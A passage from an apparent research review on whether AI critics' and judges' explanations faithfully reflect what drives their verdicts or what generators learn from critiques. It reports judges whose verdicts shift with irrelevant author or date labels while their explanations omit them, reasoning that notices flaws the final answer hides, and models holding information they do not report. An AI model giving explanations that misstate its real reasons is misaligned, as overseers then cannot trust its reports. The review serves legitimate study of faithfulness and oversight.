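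| Text that the generator and teacher read | Average | Change from full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and reference answer | 54.57 | |
| Critique only | 53.72 | −0.85 |
| Generic message | 53.11 | −1.46 |
| Reference answer only | 48.67 | −5.90 |
| None (ordinary distillation) | 50.18 | −4.39 |

The generic message was "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." It gained 2.93 points over ordinary distillation, which is 67% of the 4.39 points gained with full feedback. Over three seeds, it averaged 52.87 and achieved 61% of the full-feedback gain.

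These shares understate how well the generic message substituted for the critique, because the full feedback also included the reference answer. A comparison with the critique alone is fairer, and it shows a difference of only 0.61 points. That result comes from a single seed, and the researchers consider differences below about 0.5 points comparable to the variation between seeds.

But the version with the generic message still relied on the critic. According to the paper's appendix, every version used the same critic, and this one replaced only the feedback text. The generator resumed after the last error the critic had found, so the diagnosis still influenced it through the position of the cut, even though the generator never read the diagnosis.

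Another experiment suggests that this position matters a great deal. When the researchers limited the critique to the first error and had the generator resume there, the average score was 51.56. It rose to 53.31 when the critique covered three errors and 53.72 when it covered all of them. So a specific explanation of the first error did worse than a generic message after the last one, which scored 53.11. None of these versions included the reference answer. Part of the reason may be that a generator that resumes early can repeat the later errors, having received no feedback on them.

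Giving the generator only the reference answer left it 1.51 points below ordinary distillation. The researchers suggest that the generator reaches the given answer without correcting its derivation, and so learns to state answers rather than reason towards them. The content of the feedback mattered here, since the generic message gave less information but led to a much better result.

The advantage of full feedback over the generic message also depends on how long the generator may write. When the researchers counted answers longer than about 16,000 tokens as wrong, the generic message scored slightly higher, 50.86 against 50.32. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, full feedback led by 1.78 points. The generator trained with full feedback was therefore better at reaching right answers in very long attempts. A reader would not guess this fairly general ability from a critique that corrects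 one line of algebra.

### Critiques that change the answers themselves

Critique-GRPO also changes the weights, but its critiques affect them only through the rewritten answers and the rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique: a statement that the solution was incorrect, the same statement with the right answer, and a step-by-step evaluation by a model. On eight reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.62 with the first kind, 45.30 with the second and 47.08 with the third, compared with 42.66 for the best reinforcement learning method without critiques. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 66.03, 66.29 and 68.26, compared with 64.46.

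The bare statement thus produced 44% of the improvement from step-by-step critiques for the first model and 41% for the second. These comparisons are less controlled than those in CGD. Each kind of critique led to different rewrites, so the generators learned from different answers. With bare statements, a rule set the reward by comparing each answer with the reference answer. With step-by-step critiques, the critic's verdict also affected the reward, so some of their advantage could come from those verdicts rather than from the explanations.

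Before training with critiques, Zhang and colleagues compared the same three kinds of critique on a frozen model. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with rewards and had it rewrite its solutions to the 29% of training questions that it got wrong in all four attempts. The bare statement and the statement with the right answer each led to a correct rewrite for 7% of these questions, compared with 55% for step-by-step critiques. Step-by-step critiques therefore gave the generator far more correct rewrites to learn from.

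Changing the model that wrote the step-by-step critiques made less difference. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.79 with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B, 47.08 with GPT-4o and 47.98 with a specialised critic with only 7 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B did almost as well with its own critiques (68.13) as in the main experiment (68.26). Three different critics are unlikely to have given the same explanations for thousands of errors. Similar averages do not prove that the generators learned the same things, but they make it risky to treat any one critic's wording as a record of what its generator learned.

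### Larger effects when the weights stay fixed

When a model only reads the critique and revises its answer, the content can matter much more. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic for Chinese grammar correction. Another model, the actor, corrected a sentence. The critic then looked for missed errors, unnecessary changes and wrong corrections, and the actor revised its sentence. The critiques did not change the actor's weights.

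The researchers measured F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the actor's edits that were right) with recall (the share of necessary edits that it made) and gives precision more weight. For Qwen3-8B, the score was 19.03 without a critic and 46.44 after one full critique. When the same critic told the actor only whether the sentence was right or wrong, the score was 18.50, slightly lower than without a critic. The actor found a few more errors than it did without a critic, but it also made more bad edits.

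Much of the gain may come from the critic giving the actor the solution. A typical critique explains that a sentence lacks an object and then recommends adding the word "system" after "electronic registration". The actor can make that edit without understanding the grammar. Chang and colleagues' method of building the critic's training data also favours such critiques, because they kept a critique only if a Qwen3-8B actor, after reading it, produced exactly the reference sentence. This filter tests well whether a critique leads to the right edit, but a critique with a wrong explanation could still pass. In a separate check of 200 training examples, human annotators judged the analysis and advice valid in 95% of cases, so most of the explanations were at least correct about the grammar.

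The gain was also much smaller for an actor that had already trained on grammar correction. Its score rose from 52.48 to 54.46.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested critiques of causal reasoning, again without changing any weights. Suppose people who take vitamins are healthier, and a model concludes that giving everyone vitamins would improve their health. The model has treated a correlation as the effect of an intervention, although wealth, for example, might explain both the vitamin use and the better health. A causal critique points out an unexamined common cause like this, called a confounder. Chang and Geng selected scenarios that each model had got wrong and compared causal critiques with feedback about the outcome alone.

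How much an explanation helps depends heavily on the model that receives it. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its errors after the outcome feedback and 90.5% after the causal critique. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% and 77.6%. The other four models already corrected at least 89.8% after the outcome feedback. The critique added between 2 and 6 percentage points for three of them, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from correcting all 12 of its errors to correcting 10.

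A causal critique also contains more text and more hints than outcome feedback, so Chang and Geng tested whether the causal content itself mattered, and found that it did (p = 0.006). Some of their critiques drew on the benchmark's own material, which could point towards the right answer, but critiques written without access to the answer worked as well. These results concern effects within a single conversation, and Chang and Geng leave training a language model on such critiques to future work.

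The following table shows how much of the improvement from a full critique remained when the model received only an uninformative message, such as a statement that its answer was wrong.

| Experiment | What changed | No critique | Uninformative message | Full critique | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGD, MATH-500 | Weights | 50.6 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 69% |
| CriticOPD, three seeds | Weights | 50.08 | 52.87 | 54.65 | 61% |
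| Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Weights | 42.66 | 44.62 | 47.08 | 44% |
| Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | Weights | 64.46 | 66.03 | 68.26 | 41% |
| Rewriting failed solutions, Qwen2.5-7B | Context | 0 | 7.05 | 55.37 | 13% |
| Chinese grammar, Qwen3-8B | Context | 19.03 | 18.50 | 46.44 | None |
| Causal questions, GPT-4 Turbo | Context | 0 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 35% |
| Causal questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Context | 0 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 98% |

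The rows are only roughly comparable. The zeros occur because the questions were selected from those the model had failed, and the CGD figure without a critique is from before training. Still, in most of the experiments with frozen models, an uninformative message worked much less well than a critique, while in the training experiments it kept at least 41% of the gain. One reason is that a frozen model has little besides the critique to guide its revision. During training, the generator also learns from the teacher's refined answers in CGD, from the cut and the teacher's probabilities in CriticOPD, and from rewards in Critique-GRPO. A large effect on a single revision is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect on learning.

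### When the learned change is a readable prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation improves a model's prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every question, without changing the model's weights. The system therefore stores what it learns as text rather than in weights, so anyone can compare it with the feedback.

One popular approach treats written feedback as if it were a gradient, the quantity that tells a training algorithm in which direction to change each weight. After the model answers a question, a language model explains how the answer should change. It then explains how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and finally rewrites the prompt. If θ is the prompt, ŷ the answer and L the loss, these steps are meant to correspond to the chain rule,

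∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) × (∂L/∂ŷ),

followed by a small step that lowers the loss.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the feedback works like a gradient. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operations and logic puzzles about liars. In some runs they gave the optimiser wrong answers as if they were correct, such as the next option in the list for the science questions. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with runs that used the right answers, although a gradient computed from wrong answers should push the model towards those answers and make it worse.

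Leaving out the correct answers hurt performance only on the logic puzzles. Merging the steps into a single request for a better prompt also did significantly worse only on the logic puzzles, and only when the system accepted each new prompt without first checking it on other questions. Even asking a language model to improve the prompt without any examples or feedback raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Using feedback still did better than this on the arithmetic and the logic puzzles.

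Melcer and colleagues think optimisation most likely works mainly by improving general instructions. The new prompts may include instructions to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to be concise to stay within the length limit. They rarely include insights from particular questions. This would explain why wrong answers did little damage. Feedback supporting the wrong option in a chemistry question can still produce the instruction to think step by step, which helps with other questions.

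Someone who saw only the feedback from such a run would be misled about what the system had learned. The feedback would be full of mistaken chemistry, suggesting that the model had become worse at science, but the prompt would show a change in how the model approaches questions in general.

These experiments cannot rule out small effects. With 30 runs for each method, the main comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss of accuracy. The versions that checked new prompts on other questions had only five runs each and a 12% chance of detecting such a loss. Results about prompts also do not carry over directly to weights, which training can change in many ways that no written instruction could. But the experiments show that feedback can improve a system even when the feedback's specific claims are false and the system does not adopt them.

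### Influence without description

The CGD experiment is good evidence that a critique's content can influence learning. Comparing a detailed critique with a generic one can show that the generator learns different things when trained with each. But the detailed critique is faithful only if its text matches what the generator learned from training with it, and we can't determine that from a difference between two test scores.

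In the fraction example, suppose developers train two generators on unit fractions, one with the critic's explanation of common denominators and the other with a message that its answers are wrong. If the explanation leads to more correct rewrites and the first generator scores far higher after training, the explanation influenced what that generator learned. But the generator may have learned only the shortcut, in which case the explanation caused the improvement but wrongly describes what the generator learned.

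A critique can also describe what a generator learned without having influenced it. Suppose both generators instead learn the general rule from the same worked solutions, which include many fractions with other numerators. The experiment would find no effect of the critique's content, but the explanation of common denominators would still correctly describe what each generator had learned, because the worked solutions use the same method.

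A more informative experiment would vary what the critique recommends and check whether the learned change varies accordingly. One critic could tell its generator to use a common denominator, and another could tell its generator to convert the fractions to decimals. If each generator then used its recommended method without seeing a critique, the content would have affected which method they learned and not just how much they improved. The CGD, CriticOPD and Critique-GRPO experiments measured only overall test scores and some general properties of the answers, such as their length. They did not check whether the errors named in the critiques became rarer. Melcer and colleagues came closest to such a test by supplying wrong answers that pointed the feedback in a definite direction, but the prompts did not measurably shift that way.

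## Does the critic report its own reasons for a verdict?

A critic often produces both a verdict, such as a score or a choice between two answers, and an explanation of it. Training can use the two differently. In Critique-GRPO, for example, a step-by-step critique guides the generator's rewrite, while the critic's verdict affects the reward. Suppose a critic gives the answer 2/5 a low score because it is short, but writes that the generator should have found a common denominator. The reward then pushes the generator towards longer answers, while a reader of the explanation would think it is learning about fractions.

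Most of the evidence on whether critics report their real reasons comes from studies of judges, the usual term in research papers for models that score or compare answers. A judge acts as a critic when it also explains its verdicts.

### Detecting a flaw and describing it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company OpenAI, was an early attempt to measure the problem. The researchers trained each model on several tasks together, including writing an answer, saying whether an answer contained flaws (discrimination), and writing critiques that point out a flaw. The answers were usually summaries of some aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Because the same model learned all of these tasks, the researchers expected that any information it had about a mistake when answering would also be available to it when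 critiquing.

A yes-or-no judgement is hard to compare directly with a written critique, so Saunders and colleagues measured how well each could be used to pick the better of two answers. The generator answered each question twice. To test discrimination, they selected the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed. To test critiquing, they had the model criticise both answers, asked people whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and selected the answer with the less serious valid criticism. People then compared the selected answer with an ordinary answer from the generator. Perfect selection would win 75% of these comparisons, because half of the time the selected answer is the ordinary one, which counts as half a win, and otherwise it is the better of the two, which counts as a full win.

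The gap between discriminating and critiquing is the win rate of selection by discrimination minus the win rate of selection by critique. If discrimination won 62% of comparisons and critique won 57%, the gap would be 5 points, which would suggest that the model detected some flaws it could not explain.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique must name a part of a formula that the answer doesn't satisfy. The gap was negative for six-digit addition and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, so critiques worked better than discrimination on those tasks. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries but had about as large a gap as smaller models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary for general readers, concludes that the models know about some problems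 they "can't or don't articulate".

A model can show a positive gap without having found a flaw that it left out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a human labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. The style would then be a real basis for the verdict, and a faithful explanation would have to mention it. A critique that names a missing detail could be correct about the summary and still misreport why the model objected.

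The measurement also favours critiques over discrimination, because the model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and a person will discard it if it is wrong, while no one filters the model's discrimination in this way. The models also had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so a critique did not show that the model had judged the answer flawed.

More recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal objections that the answer omits. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to false assumptions in requests for recommendations. It reports that in 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%), the reasoning identified a faulty premise but the final answer did not mention it.

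Models can also react to an error without commenting on it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and the models could still recover and give the right final answer. When the models made the errors themselves, the highest recovery rate was 1.9%, and every other rate was below 1%. These low rates give little reason to think that models silently detect most of their own errors.

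### Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

Another approach is to check whether a judge gives the reasons that people give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls this measure rationale consistency. The team started with pairs of answers that human experts had compared, then used GPT-5 to split the experts' explanations into separate points, leaving out vague remarks. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 examples with three to seven points each.

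The judge being tested lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the judge's reasons with the human ones. It gives human reason i and judge's reason j a score s(i, j) from 0, for no match, to 1, for a full match. Each reason can belong to only one matched pair, so a judge cannot cover several human points with one broad remark. Among all the allowed ways to pair up the reasons, the method takes the one with the highest total score, S. For one example,

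consistency = S / (number of human reasons),

and rationale consistency is the average over all examples. It is a form of recall, the share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B, as did OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini. The expert made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and B failed to mention playing in advance. o3 made all of these points except the one about hashtags, so its consistency was 3/4. o3-mini made none of them and scored 0/4. It praised B's emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but did not mention that A's ads were too long.

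Wang and colleagues tested 19 models released over the preceding year, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best scored only about 0.4. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's across the benchmark, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. But their measure directly shows only how far the judge's stated reasons agree with human ones, so it measures correctness and plausibility. o3-mini may really have preferred B because of its emoji and heading, in which case its explanation was faithful but its judgement was poor. o3 may have formed an overall impression and then listed the faults an expert would be expected to list. A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two human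 experts would give the same reasons.

The measure is still useful as indirect evidence. If a judge never lists the character limit, there is no reason to believe that the limit determined its verdict. If a judge lists the limit and correctly reports which ads exceed it, the judge at least had access to that information.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one version only for its verdict, with 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for the judge's reasons, which is higher when more of them match human reasons and when the matches come early in its list. For example, if there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the share of its reasons that match is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 by the third.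 Adding these shares and dividing by the number of human reasons gives a score of (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42, so the judge receives a reward of 0.42 if its verdict is right.

| Judge | Consistency on the main benchmark | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding the judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised consistency from 25% to 37% on the kind of data used in training, but by only 1.4 percentage points on creative writing. Rewarding verdicts alone lowered consistency on both, even though the two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training. It also made the judge's reasons less specific. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, but fell to 0.05% when the reward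 included reasons.

A judge can thus keep giving good verdicts while its explanations get worse. Conversely, when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict solved this, since the judge then needed both a good list of reasons and the right verdict. But it could still earn the full reward even if its verdict did not depend on the list.

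Some evidence suggests that the reasons and the verdict were connected. Rewarding the reasons made the verdicts more accurate on two other benchmarks, raising the larger judge's average from 80.3% to 84.6%. A generator trained with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. Learning to produce better reasons therefore changed what the judge rewarded, but this does not show that each explanation lists what decided its verdict.

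### Changing the labels and keeping the answers fixed

A more direct test is to change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the experimenters know one of the real influences on the verdict and can check whether the explanation mentions it. In an early version of this test, *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels about an answer's age and source shifted verdicts, but the explanations did not mention the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues, whose experiment with made-up dates was mentioned earlier, extended the test to other labels and more models.

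Some of the effects were very large. Labelling one story's author as educated and the other's as uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 percentage points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Swapping the dates on the stories shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. Someone who relied on these explanations would wrongly predict that swapping the labels makes no difference.

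Explanations can leave out an influence on the verdict, and they can also mention labels that had no clear effect. On factual questions, 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations referred to labels describing the authors as black or white, although swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. The experiments used 100 pairs from each dataset and models that have since been replaced, so the exact rates may not apply to current critics.

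In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) also examined whether explanations change when the verdict stays the same. They gave five judge models with 7 to 9 billion weights each pairs of summaries of 1,000 documents. In the main comparisons, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either one.

The judges saw each pair under several conditions. In the blind condition, there were no labels. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program that extracts sentences, although in these pairs a language model had written both. The flipped labels reversed the attributions, and the placebo labels were credible-looking badges that carried no information. The table gives the number of times out of 1,000 that each judge chose summary 1 when asked for a verdict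 and a short explanation:

| Judge | Blind | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the results for flipped labels contradict each other. If the judges favoured whichever summary was labelled as written by a language model, flipping the labels should have pushed them towards summary 2. In the counts above, all five judges instead chose summary 1 more often than in the blind condition. But another table in the paper reports shifts of 21 to 25 percentage points towards summary 2, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In a separate check where the summaries were identical and only the labels differed,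 the judges declared a tie in at least 976 of 1,000 cases, which suggests that labels matter mainly when the texts differ.

To study the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

distance = (1 − cosine similarity)/2.

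The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The reported averages, between 0.75 and 0.81, would mean that the explanations were further apart than unrelated texts. That is implausible for two comments on the same summaries, so the figures are doubtful evidence of the substantial rewriting that Tapwal and colleagues infer from them.

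Their experiment with padded summaries gives more believable figures. They added redundant text to one summary and again looked at cases where the verdict did not change. The average distance was 0.14 to 0.18, and 30 to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the added cue, for example by treating extra length as a merit. When the researchers told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the average distance rose to between 0.22 and 0.28, and 48 to 70% of explanations matched the cue. The criteria gave the explanations more structure but made them more susceptible to padding.

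An explanation can change and still be faithful. The padding may have changed the judge's reasons without changing its verdict, and even a small change to a prompt can change a model's wording. But if the judge's reasons stayed the same, two explanations that give different reasons cannot both be complete.

### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the chosen answer before the reason, and Tapwal and colleagues used the same order in their basic set-up. Such an explanation can still be faithful if the model correctly reconstructs what led to the verdict.

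Writing an explanation before giving a verdict does seem to affect the verdict. In the main experiments of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges wrote a detailed explanation first. When told to give only the verdict, they judged less consistently on both easy and hard questions. This is good evidence of an effect, though the explanation could help for reasons other than the ones it states.

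Tapwal and colleagues tried to make the verdict depend on stated evidence. In their method, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It then scores both summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and the scores determine the verdict.

With locked evidence, the labels had almost no effect. The judges declared 816 to 937 ties per 1,000 pairs in every condition, and otherwise chose each summary about equally often. After seeing flipped labels and then the "true" ones, judges with locked evidence changed their verdicts in 5 to 22% of cases, compared with 75 to 85% for judges without it. On padded summaries, 15 to 26% of explanations matched the cue.

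The ties were mostly appropriate, since two human annotators who each compared 100 pairs declared ties in 94 and 92 of them. But a judge that always declared a tie would also be unaffected by labels, so the test needs pairs in which one summary is better. In training, a tie between two answers does not show the generator which to prefer. Locking the notes does not make them faithful, because a label could influence which passages the judge quotes.

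Tapwal and colleagues describe insensitivity to labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. They tested only summarisation and did not report confidence intervals or results from several random seeds. Their results support checking whether irrelevant labels change a critic's verdicts, but do not show how often larger critics invent reasons.

### Evidence from inside the judge

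Researchers can also look for a judge's reasons in its hidden states rather than in what it writes. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of a neural network computes as it processes a text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, investigated how irrelevant cues alter these numbers. They made versions of answers to 4,500 questions with added cues such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Cues reporting negative reviewer opinions lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale, although the answers had not changed.

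For each kind of cue, the researchers compared the hidden states with and without it and estimated the typical direction of the difference, v. They then changed the hidden state h at one layer while the judge was scoring an answer:

h′ = h + αv.

With a positive α, the judge scored a clean answer much as if the negative cue were present. With a negative α, the score for an answer containing the cue was close to the original score. Random directions of the same size had effects at least ten times smaller. The direction for a different kind of cue had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than that of the matching direction but still well above random, so the directions for different cues only partly overlap.

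These directions also helped predict unfair scores on three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them. A simple predictor based on the directions scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given only the text scored 0.63. The judge's hidden state therefore contained information about the error it was about to make that was hard to get from the text.

This is stronger evidence about what can cause a verdict than anything the judge might write, but Xu and colleagues claim only that changing the hidden state along these directions is sufficient to change the score. The judge may normally reach a biased score in some other way. They also estimated the directions from cases in which the cue had shifted the score by at least two points, and examined the hidden states of only three models, with 8 to 14 billion weights. By default, their judges gave a score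 without written reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether an explanation would have mentioned the cue.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) returned to Saunders and colleagues' question of whether a model contains information that it does not report. It used LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's internal activations, to predict the human labels, and it was right 84.6% of the time.

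Part of the probe's success came from surface features. On this benchmark, the shorter answer is usually better, and a rule based on length alone is right about 80% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contained information about which answer was better, even when their verdicts were wrong. On two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time, the probe had no such advantage.

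Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about such information: a probe can read it from the judge's activations, changing the activations changes the verdict, and the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They have evidence for the first two but not the third. A critic might therefore write a correct explanation from information that it has but did not use in its verdict. A probe would confirm that the critic had the information, but the explanation would still misreport its reasons for the verdict.

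Mukherjee and Sitaram also had a judge label pairs of answers from LLMBar, then trained a small generator to favour the answers the judge chose. The generator agreed with human preferences on 46.3% of 80 test pairs. When the labels came instead from a probe on the same judge's activations, agreement rose to 78.7%, close to the 82.5% obtained with human labels. The judge's activations contained information that could have trained the generator well, but its verdicts did not convey that information. An explanation that accurately described the better answer would not have changed this, because the training used only the verdicts.

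## Can a critic tell why another model made a mistake?

A critique often gives a reason for the generator's error, for example, that the generator added the numerators and denominators of two fractions, forgot a condition or misread the question. This is a claim about what caused the error inside another model, and it needs more evidence than a claim about arithmetic.

### What one answer leaves open

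The argument against trusting these diagnoses has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The critic sees only text, usually the question, the generator's answer and perhaps a reference answer.
2. Different causes inside a generator can produce the same text.
3. Therefore the text alone does not settle which cause was at work.

The fraction example confirms the second premise. At least three causes would make a generator answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3, but a second sum can separate them:

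| Possible cause | 1/2 + 1/3 | 2/3 + 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the tops and adds the bottoms | 2/5 | 3/7 |
| Puts the number of fractions over the sum of the denominators | 2/5 | 2/7 |
| Memorised one wrong sum but otherwise adds correctly | 2/5 | 11/12 |

The first premise is true of methods such as CriticOPD only because their designers chose to show the critic a single failed solution. A developer could instead give the critic twenty answers, or let it question the generator further. The argument therefore shows that one answer is too little evidence, but not whether more would be enough.

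In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of questioning. An investigating model edits a prompt, collects new responses from the target model and measures whether an unexpected behaviour becomes rarer. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. A critic could correctly point out that the function adds 2 after rounding, so the top value is 9 + 2 = 11, but that would not explain why Gemma got it wrong. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled Gemma about the range.

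Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost one to two dollars, far more effort than reading a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about how behaviour changes with the prompt, and make no claim about the computation inside the model or the training data behind it. Two generators could both add tops and bottoms, one with a general procedure and the other with a collection of heuristics. The difference may not matter for predicting the next answer, but it matters for working out what training has to change. Activations could in principle narrow the causes further, though tools that read them did not help an outside model in this study.

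### What a knowledgeable critic can guess

A critic can be right about the cause of a mistake even if the text doesn't establish it. Suppose that nine in ten generators that answer 2/5 have added the tops and the bottoms. A critic that always gives this diagnosis will be right 90% of the time without learning anything about the particular generator. The mistake is well known, and *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), a study of misconceptions in mathematics, uses this sum as its opening example.

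Karvonen and colleagues found some support for this view. They took four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had identified with an interpretability tool, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses. For every behaviour, each model included the reported cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In one case, a model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer. Opus 4.1 guessed this cause first in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 in six. But the study tested only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so their wording may have given hints.

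Choosing between plausible causes is harder than listing them. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read Gemma's response and judged whether a proposed edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. It correctly judged 73% of the edits that did and 74% of those that did not, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had selected behaviours with a fairly clear cause. A strong critic can often work out what drove another model's behaviour, but a critique that gives one cause without alternatives or probabilities doesn't show how often such guesses are wrong.

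A critic's knowledge of common errors also comes largely from what people have written about human mistakes. A textbook on fractions will probably cover the mistake of adding 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5, but a programming textbook is less likely to mention that a reader might go by a function's name, such as "max", instead of its code.

### Tests on students with known misconceptions

Research on tutoring tests diagnosis more directly, because the researchers can know the correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues turned 101 documented misconceptions into programs that simulate students, each consistently applying a faulty rule. A language model saw one wrong solution from a simulated student and had to predict that student's answer to another problem. For example, one student treats √(a² + b²) as a + b, so it gives 13 for √(x² + 25) when x is 8. Asked for the straight-line distance after walking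 8 blocks east and 3 north, it should answer 11.

Nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters solved 66% of the problems on average. They predicted the student's wrong answer 56% of the time when the new problem had the same form as the old one, but 40% of the time when the form changed. Showing them the student's working raised the latter figure to 46%.

Some failures came from trouble following a faulty rule, not from misdiagnosis. Even when the researchers described the misconception in words, the models produced the matching wrong answer only 32% of the time. The models were also weaker than today's best critics. But a simulated student that always applies one rule should be easier to diagnose than a generator that may combine several.

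*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and diagnosis separately in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To diagnose a mistake, the models chose from a list of 55 misconceptions, so random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. Mistral-7B was the best of the five at detecting mistakes in a dataset that mixed right and wrong answers, but the worst at diagnosing them, with at most 25.5% correct. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.5% on diagnosis, although it was only moderately good at detection. A critic's success at finding errors is therefore a poor guide to whether its diagnoses are right.

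The models then tutored simulated students, and the researchers gave some tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis. This barely changed how often the students solved a new problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that the tutors made little use of the diagnosis. A student's improvement is therefore weak evidence that the tutor's diagnosis was right, just as a generator's improvement is weak evidence that its critic's diagnosis was right.

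*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models inferred students' misconceptions better than simple baselines did, but worse than methods that modelled the misconceptions explicitly.

A misconception can still lead to a right answer. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) uses 20,964 responses from real students to 15 maths questions, and each response includes a short written explanation. In 1.6% of the responses, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. CriticOPD sends only failed solutions to its critic, so the critic would never receive such a case. It would also never receive solutions in which a generator uses the fraction shortcut on unit fractions, because the shortcut always gives the right answer there.

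### Finding an error is not diagnosing it

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports an experiment on error recognition that could easily be mistaken for evidence of diagnosis. The teacher model often went wrong when it continued the 85 incorrect solutions, yet 73 to 81% of the errors it flagged in them were real. Length alone does not explain its failures, because its accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when it continued correct solutions.

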